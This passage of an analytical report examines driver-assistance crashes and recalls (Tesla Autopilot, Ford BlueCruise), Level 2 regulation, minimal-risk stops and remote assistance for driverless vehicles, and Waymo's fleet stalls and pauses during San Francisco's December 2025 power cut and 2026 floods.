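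Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023 to update Autopilot. Drivers could still use Autopilot away from highways, but the update checked their attention more strictly as the car approached traffic lights or stop signs, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The update also increased monitoring just after activation, enlarged the warnings, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Drivers could now also set Autopilot to start with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that setting on, steering by hand switched off the speed control too, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was less likely to think Autopilot was still steering.

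NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99 percent of the cars had the update by January 2026. It is less clear whether the update works. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this in April 2024, covering use in unsuitable environments among other things (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while moving.

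Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little unless we know how many miles the cars drove, and the inquiry appears to be still open. Tesla's choice of remedy is informative, though. The company acknowledged that drivers were using Autopilot off the highway, and it responded by checking their attention more closely rather than blocking that use, even though the car could already tell highways from other roads.

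### BlueCruise crashes on permitted roads

Ford allowed hands-free driving only on certain mapped roads, and two fatal crashes in early 2024 happened on those roads. In both, a Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at almost 75 miles per hour on Interstate 10 struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour. At long range, the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect that system to recognise a stationary car reliably in such conditions.

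The car was on a permitted road at a permitted speed when it met something it was unlikely to handle. The owner's manual warned that the car might not detect unlit vehicles at night but did not mention the 65 mile-per-hour cut-off, so even a driver who had read it all would not have known about the cut-off. Ford could have capped hands-free driving at 65, although many buyers would not want a car that holds them below the speed limit.

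The driver was looking at the navigation screen for four of the last five seconds. BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also expects a warning when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count.

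The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds. At least 10 of those seconds came before the final five. A car that met the European criterion would therefore have warned him with at least five seconds and about 167 metres left, unless a longer look at the road had reset the count. But he had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and gone back to the screen.

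The Philadelphia crash, a week later, killed two people. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. She was driving at about 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. BlueCruise stayed on because the lanes were still wide enough. When investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the monitoring camera classified the driver as looking through the windscreen.

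The NTSB praised Ford for limiting BlueCruise to mapped roads, but recommended changes to its other safeguards. It wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, restrict speeding more tightly, and make the camera detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones in the driver's line of sight.

### How people supervise

In everyday driving, people behave much as the drivers in the crashes did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied 14 people new to such systems as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes how researchers tracked the car's attention warnings. The drivers triggered 3,858 of them in just over 12,000 miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation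 tech* (2024). That is about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel.

A nudge of the steering wheel satisfied the sensor, but it is poor evidence that the driver had looked at the road. The Teslas had only that sensor at the time, and a good camera would be harder to satisfy with a nudge. In a companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, 29 volunteers were distracted 30 percent of the time, Malay Mail (2024) reported. The groups in both studies were small.

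In a survey of owners that the NTSB cites, the share who were comfortable treating their driver assistance as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the manufacturer.

Driver assistance that stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections may help keep drivers attentive. Owners of cars with such systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These figures reflect what people say they would do, and cautious drivers may have chosen those cars.

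The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) first rated partial driving automation systems on their safeguards against misuse in March 2024. It tested 14 systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Distraction would matter less if driver assistance prevented more crashes than distraction causes. Cicchino, of the IIHS, looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states, covering Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She counted the motorway crashes that driver assistance ought to prevent, such as those caused by drifting out of a lane.

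BMWs with driver assistance did not crash significantly less often than those with only lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car starts to drift. The Nissans with driver assistance crashed less often on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or lower, where drivers would seldom have had the system on. Something else probably explains much of the difference, perhaps better headlights or more careful owners. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that driver assistance prevents crashes.

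Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Nissans with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and BMWs with both features had 13 percent fewer. Adding driver assistance to the existing safety features brought no further reduction in either make.

These are old systems, and the data show which cars had them, not when they were on. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit from newer ones. Raw crash rates would be misleading here, as they can be for robotaxis, because interstates carry 26 percent of American miles but account for only 10 percent of crashes. If people used a system only on interstates and it had no effect, its crash rate per mile would still be 62 percent below the average for all roads (1 − 10/26).

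### The makers' reply

Manufacturers respond that they warn drivers and that drivers remain responsible. Tesla's lawyers argued in the Benavides case that a carmaker cannot be held responsible for reckless drivers, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Newsday reported that Ford responded to the BlueCruise investigation by saying the system is not fully autonomous and monitors whether drivers pay attention.

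There is a good case for holding the driver responsible. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as a cause in all its Level 2 investigations. The driver in Philadelphia would have been dangerous in any car, and prosecutors charged her with homicide. Carmakers also sell cars that can go much faster than any speed limit, and we mostly blame the driver for speeding.

The evidence is against the assumption that a warned driver will supervise. The drivers in NHTSA's sample had satisfied Autopilot's checks before they crashed, and the one in San Antonio had received two warnings within half a minute. Clearer manuals would not have helped much, because the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the crashes it investigated. After months of uneventful trips, these drivers had come to expect the car to handle the driving safely. People are poor at watching for rare failures,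 as Bainbridge argued about industrial operators long before these cars existed.

The argument that the driver is to blame is weakest where the maker could easily have enforced the limit. A car with satellite positioning and a road map can detect that it is on a road with intersections, and Ford already uses the software needed to prevent Autopilot from starting there in its own hands-free system. The argument is stronger in the case of a stopped car on a dark motorway, because nobody had a sensor good enough to enforce the limit reliably. Even there, the maker could have lowered the top speed or told drivers about the limitation. A driver can be mainly to blame for a crash that the manufacturer could have prevented more easily.

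### Rules and investigations as of December 2026

UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, comes closest to requiring enforcement of a system's boundaries. Manufacturers must define those boundaries, and the system must alert the driver and withdraw its assistance in a controlled way when it detects that it has crossed one. This works when the car can detect the boundary, such as the end of a motorway, but is much less effective when it can't. The United States does not apply the regulation.

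Since July 2026, the European Union has also required all new cars to have a camera-based or similar system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not driver assistance is on. The warnings make drivers pay attention but don't prevent them from using driver assistance outside its intended conditions.

American policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5. In its March 2026 report, the NTSB found no comprehensive federal guidelines for Level 2 and asked the Department of Transportation to write them, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and to require new cars to record when driver assistance is on.

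NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) fails to detect when poor visibility degrades its cameras' view. The system, a more capable Level 2 system than Autopilot, relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the degraded view or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

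Even when drivers can see glare, they cannot tell which vehicles the cameras have stopped detecting. In March 2026 the regulator widened the case from 2.4 to 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to the stage required before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026).

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal American crashes from federal filings. The public versions of those records are heavily redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Tesla had designed the system for the roads or weather involved.

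## Stopping safely and pausing a fleet when no driver is present

Every safeguard for driver assistance relies on a person in the driver's seat. Our truck has no one there, so it must complete the fallback itself, and the people who can help are miles away.

### From slowing down to recovery

Suppose the truck is travelling at 80 km/h on a winter evening, and the road temperature is falling quickly towards its 3°C limit.

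| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The truck drops to 50 km/h with its hazard lights on | Faster traffic closes in from behind |
| Choose a place | It compares a rest area 6 km ahead, a wide shoulder 900 m ahead and its own lane | A broken-down car already occupies the shoulder |
| Stop | It pulls over and holds its brakes | The shoulder is icier than the lane |
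| Signal | The hazard lights stay on, and the truck alerts its control centre | Nobody is there to put out warning triangles |
| Get help | A remote assistant looks at the camera images and decides what is needed | The connection is down, or every assistant is busy |
| Recover | A technician drives the truck away or has it towed | The same ice delays the technician |

The truck slows down first because it may need far more room to stop later. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h and only 96 metres from 50 km/h.

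### Where the vehicle stops

The safest place for other people is usually the hardest to reach.

| Place | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | The truck needs to do very little driving | Traffic behind must brake or change lanes |
| On the shoulder | The lane stays open | A passing vehicle may drift into the truck, and some bridges and roadworks have no shoulder |
| Off the road, such as in a rest area | The truck is away from fast traffic | The truck must keep driving for longer, perhaps with a fault or on ice |

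A truck that has lost most of its sensors may have no better choice than to stop in its own lane, but it endangers others until somebody moves it. In a hypothetical case where 1,200 vehicles an hour approach in that lane and one in 10,000 fails to avoid the truck, the chance of a crash is about 6 percent in half an hour and 21 percent in two hours. A company that recovers vehicles quickly can therefore make the same stop less dangerous. If the truck were instead on the shoulder, and we assume that only one passing vehicle in a million would hit it there, the risk over two hours would be about 0.2 percent.

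The Honda that a Ford hit on Interstate 10 had also stopped in a lane at night. City traffic is slower and drivers are more likely to avoid a stationary car, but one stopped car can block a whole street and keep a fire engine from getting through.

### What counts as a failed stop

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 list events that concern regulators after approval. One is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a minimal risk condition. During drafting, a question came up about whether stopping in a bad place counts as such a failure.

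According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed revising this item in April 2026. SAE reasoned that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define, or when it reached the condition but came into conflict with other traffic on the way. On this reading, if our truck cut off a car and then stopped just beyond a blind bend, its maker would not have to report a failed stop.

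Authorities that count only failures to stop would therefore miss some of the most dangerous stops, such as those in the middle of the road.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that not every stationary vehicle qualifies. He also thinks that where a vehicle stops affects its level of automation. If a vehicle waiting for remote help continues safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 arguably the better label.

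A minimum standard for where vehicles may stop would have to allow for faults, because a rule against stopping in a lane could push a truck with failing brakes to keep driving in search of a shoulder. Regulators could instead require the vehicle to go to the safest place it can still reach, and require a report whenever it stops in live traffic so that they can track how often this happens.

### Advice and remote driving

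A remote assistant gives advice when the vehicle requests it, while the automated driving system stays in control. A remote driver operates the steering and brakes from another location.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants take requests from a common pool rather than watching particular cars, and an exchange usually lasts seconds. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance, Waymo wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

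Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Either is short enough for advice about a blocked street. In remote driving, the picture has to reach the driver and the command has to travel back, so at 250 milliseconds each way, a vehicle at 80 km/h covers 11 metres before it can respond to what the driver saw. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

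Companies draw the line in different places:

- Aurora's remote staff cannot drive its trucks. If nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Aurora (2026).
- Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. They can take control only when the car is stationary or almost so.
- Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026, the company had never used it outside training.

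Tesla's speed limit of 10 miles per hour makes a 300-millisecond delay much less dangerous, because the car moves only 1.3 metres in that time. This kind of remote driving is also closer to recovery than to fallback, because the car has already stopped.

A remote assistant's advice can still lead to bad driving. All seven companies that the senator's office questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous suggestions. But the office's report describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

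A vehicle can readily reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is much less able to check advice about what a sign or signal means, because it requests that advice when its own interpretation is uncertain. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive help, so outsiders cannot tell how much the vehicles' safety depends on good advice.

### A domain based on the ability to stop

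Remote help could in principle let a vehicle travel outside its operational design domain. Our truck's domain excludes roadworks where a person directs traffic by hand, but a remote driver might steer it through. If the connection failed halfway, the truck would have to stop by itself among workers and machinery.

Brettin and colleagues describe a choice between two unsatisfactory uses of remote operation. The vehicle has a backup while it is inside the automated system's operational design domain, but it should not need a remote driver there. It does need one outside the domain, where it has no dependable backup.

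They propose a separate domain for remote operation, limited by whether the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection. To define it, a developer would

1. list the conditions in which remote operation might be useful, such as rain or roadworks;
2. establish in which of them the vehicle can stop with acceptable risk after losing the connection;
3. allow remote operation only in those conditions;
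4. monitor the limits during the trip, and hand control back or start the stop before the vehicle crosses one.

In one example, an automated system can drive on a dry highway with an 80 km/h limit, but not in rain. A remote operator can continue in rain because the vehicle can stop itself safely on a wet road if the connection fails. Neither the automated driving nor the safe stop works in snow. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter, even if a remote operator could steer well through snow while connected.

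Most earlier approaches define the area for remote driving by the quality of the mobile network. Good coverage still helps keep the service running, but the operator cannot guarantee it, because phone masts and other users' traffic are outside its control. Under the proposal, the company loses a trip if the connection fails, but safety depends on equipment in the vehicle.

Brettin and colleagues do not calculate a speed limit, but one follows from their principle. Suppose a vehicle needs one second to detect a lost connection and then brakes at 3 m/s², gently enough for traffic behind to react. At 80 km/h it travels about 105 metres before it stops. If its backup sensors work reliably only to 40 metres in rain, its speed *v*, in metres per second, must satisfy

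v × 1 + v² / (2 × 3) ≤ 40

which gives 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. Detecting the lost connection in half a second would raise the limit to about 51 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² instead, with the one-second delay, would raise it to 60, but a car close behind might not stop in time. A vehicle that has to reach the shoulder also needs to detect what is beside and behind it, which could lower the limit further.

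The main objection is cost. Remote operation appeals to companies partly because it could let them avoid the hardest parts of Level 4, yet the researchers acknowledge that a vehicle able to stop by itself in all these conditions is Level 4. They reply that a system that only has to stop is easier to build than one that must complete the trip. They want a dedicated system for stopping, whereas ISO 23793-1, the 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system.

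Brettin and colleagues' principle seems right for ordinary traffic, because otherwise the people around the vehicle bear the risk of every dropped connection. They allow for possible exceptions, such as using remotely driven vehicles to rescue people in a natural disaster.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Over the next few hours, Waymo's robotaxi fleet failed, even though each car could handle most of the situations it encountered.

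Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A car that requested confirmation waited at the junction until it got an answer.

The times below come mainly from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the CPUC, California's utilities regulator.

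| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Cars begin to encounter dark signals and cross without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and some cars wait at junctions |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and returning its cars |
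| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

Waymo's public announcement of the suspension came a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025), about two hours after the surge began.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers, and Waymo warned that the total does not measure its cars' effect on traffic.

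Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. So the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but the exceptions were enough to block traffic in parts of the city.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gives a clearer picture of the harm. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles manually, and first responders moved two of them. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and several can involve the same car.)

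At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo's representative said its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number was small compared with 1,593 stops, but obstructing even one ambulance can delay a patient's care.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly persuasive, since the outage had lasted five hours before the surge and Waymo could have withdrawn cars sooner. But the cars' design also contributed, because they had no good response when an answer was slow, whereas Aurora says its trucks should pull off the road if no answer comes.

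### How help requests pile up

Remote staff can quickly fall behind. If an operator has 800 cars in a city and 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, the assistants can together answer 40 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes of driving. That produces about 20 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. When the lights go out, each car asks once every 10 minutes of driving, so at first 80 requests arrive every minute, twice as many as the assistants can handle.

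After ten minutes, about 250 cars are waiting. The queue eventually levels off, because a stationary car makes no new requests. Since the assistants release 40 cars a minute, all 800 cars get one answer every

800 / 40 = 20 minutes

Each car therefore drives for 10 minutes and waits for 10. At any moment, 400 cars are standing still.

| Change | Cars driving | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
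| Twice as many assistants | Nearly 800 | Few |
| Half the cars withdrawn | Nearly 400 | Few |
| Cars ask as seldom as on a normal day | Nearly 800 | Few |

Withdrawing 400 of the 800 cars barely reduces the operator's capacity, since the remaining 400 can do nearly all the driving that 800 did. The other cars would only block the streets. An operator that sees a queue forming should therefore immediately reduce the number of cars on the road, even if it hopes to keep the service open.

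The example also shows why a problem may appear suddenly after hours of apparent calm. If each car asked for help once every 25 minutes, the assistants would receive about 31 requests a minute and still keep up, but above 40 requests a minute the queue would build within minutes.

Real queues can be worse than this one. A waiting car blocks the cars behind it, and any robotaxis among them may request help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking each other in the pictures from San Francisco, and suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first. Staff who answer requests strictly in order could spend their time on cars that are still blocked. Smith also points out that if the outage had taken down wireless communications, which it could have, no number of assistants would have helped.

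### What Waymo changed

As its main remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut (the last row of the table). This gives the cars more context, so they can cross at dark traffic lights with fewer requests to remote assistance. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a city hearing in March that cars meeting dark lights in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

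The company also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so staff can react sooner. It gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise operational problems. City officials had complained of slow responses, including one that took almost an hour.

Removing the confirmation adds risk if the assistants sometimes caught mistakes. If they had prevented one dangerous crossing in 10,000, then 7,000 crossings without them would add 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Waymo presumably judged that the cars handle dark signals well enough to justify this risk, but it has to be right about every junction in the marked region.

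The remedy also addresses only power cuts. An earthquake could knock out the lights, fill the streets with debris and damage the phone network at the same time. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when its capacity would increase. The city therefore has little basis for judging how the fleet would perform in a different emergency.

### Flooded roads

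Flooding causes problems for a fleet more often than power cuts do. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect affected all 3,791 of the company's driverless systems. After detecting water that it might not be able to cross, a car on a faster road might carry out only the first step of a fallback, slowing but not stopping.

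Waymo introduced interim weather and map restrictions on the same day, decided on a recall four days later and began work on a permanent remedy. The restrictions made the cars less likely to encounter flood water but did not enable them to stop for it.

A month later, the company paused its Atlanta service after an unoccupied car entered flood water there, and at about the same time it paused service in Dallas and Houston because severe weather was forecast (Quartz, 2026). The restrictions had evidently not kept every car away from floods. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* quotes Smith calling a pause "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term.

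### Pausing as a limit on the whole fleet

A fleet pause stops hundreds of vehicles at once, including many that could still drive safely. In San Francisco, one robotaxi may be on a hill, well inside its operational design domain, while another is stuck in water below. The operator may still have good reason to stop both, because they share assistants and recovery crews.

Waymo's pauses over the past year differ mainly in what prompted them.

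| Start | Place | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | San Francisco | Cars already waiting at dark signals |
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | A flash flood warning |
| May 2026 | Atlanta | A car in flood water |
| May 2026 | Dallas and Houston | A forecast of severe weather |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain, flooding and stuck cars |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecasts of storms and very high tides |

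The Christmas pause was short. Small (2025), in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*, reported the next day that service had resumed.

Waymo tracked a Bay Area storm and reduced its robotaxi fleet in advance, but did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, after heavy rain had flooded streets. One robotaxi blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, also reports that the service was still down at 3 p.m.

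A smaller fleet meant that fewer cars could get stuck, and only two locations appear in that account. But the cars that remain after a partial withdrawal can still get stuck, and one stuck car can block a junction.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, announcing on Sunday 22 November that it would pause service across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited severe weather forecasts, historic king tides (the year's highest) and public safety advisories. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. The announcement shows that service had resumed after the 18 November suspension. ABC News gave no end date for the new pause.

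Passengers had a night's notice to make other plans, and no flood forced a pause while riders were in the cars. But some people lost the service on Monday, the day Mayor Daniel Lurie was advising residents to use for errands and holiday travel before the worst of the weather.

### Stopping on a forecast or after cars are stuck

Pausing a fleet before a predicted flood means giving up rides even if the flood never comes, but waiting risks stranding passengers and blocking roads. Whether an early pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the flood is and how long each pause lasts.

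Waymo's February figures of 400,000 rides a week from 3,000 vehicles work out at about 0.8 rides per vehicle per hour, so an operator with 800 cars would provide 640 rides an hour. Suppose a forecast gives a 50 percent chance of flooding. If the operator waits and the streets flood, 20 cars get stuck, 10 of them with riders, and the operator then pauses the fleet for 12 hours. The average results are as follows.

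| Policy | Rides lost | Cars stuck | Cars stranded with riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for 24 hours on the forecast | 15,360 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and pause only if cars get stuck | 3,840 | 10 | 5 |
| Pause for the 6 worst hours on the forecast | 3,840 | 0 | 0 |

The full-day pause loses 11,520 more rides than waiting does and prevents an average of 10 stuck cars, which is 1,152 lost rides for each stuck car prevented. If a lost ride costs the passenger and the company $10 between them, the pause is justified only if a stuck car does more than $11,500 of harm. A car that blocks a quiet street for 20 minutes probably does much less harm than that, but one that holds up an ambulance could easily do more.

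The short pause loses no more rides than waiting does and keeps cars from getting stuck, but it works only if the forecast gets the timing right. If the flood arrives two hours early, the cars will still be on the road.

An operator left to itself may also wait too long to pause its fleet, because pausing early means losing fares, while a blocked road mostly harms other people. But when a city asks people to stay at home, fewer of them want rides and emergency crews need the streets more. Both changes favour an early pause before a storm like the one forecast for 23 November.

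The operator needs a plan for stranded riders under any of these policies. Waymo tells passengers in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their belts fastened, but lets them leave if they judge it better, and its support staff contact them. In rising water, the right choice may change within minutes, and staff answering hundreds of other calls may not contact the passenger in time. An operator can reduce that danger by refusing new trips before the worst weather and letting current ones finish, so that the cars are empty if they get stuck.
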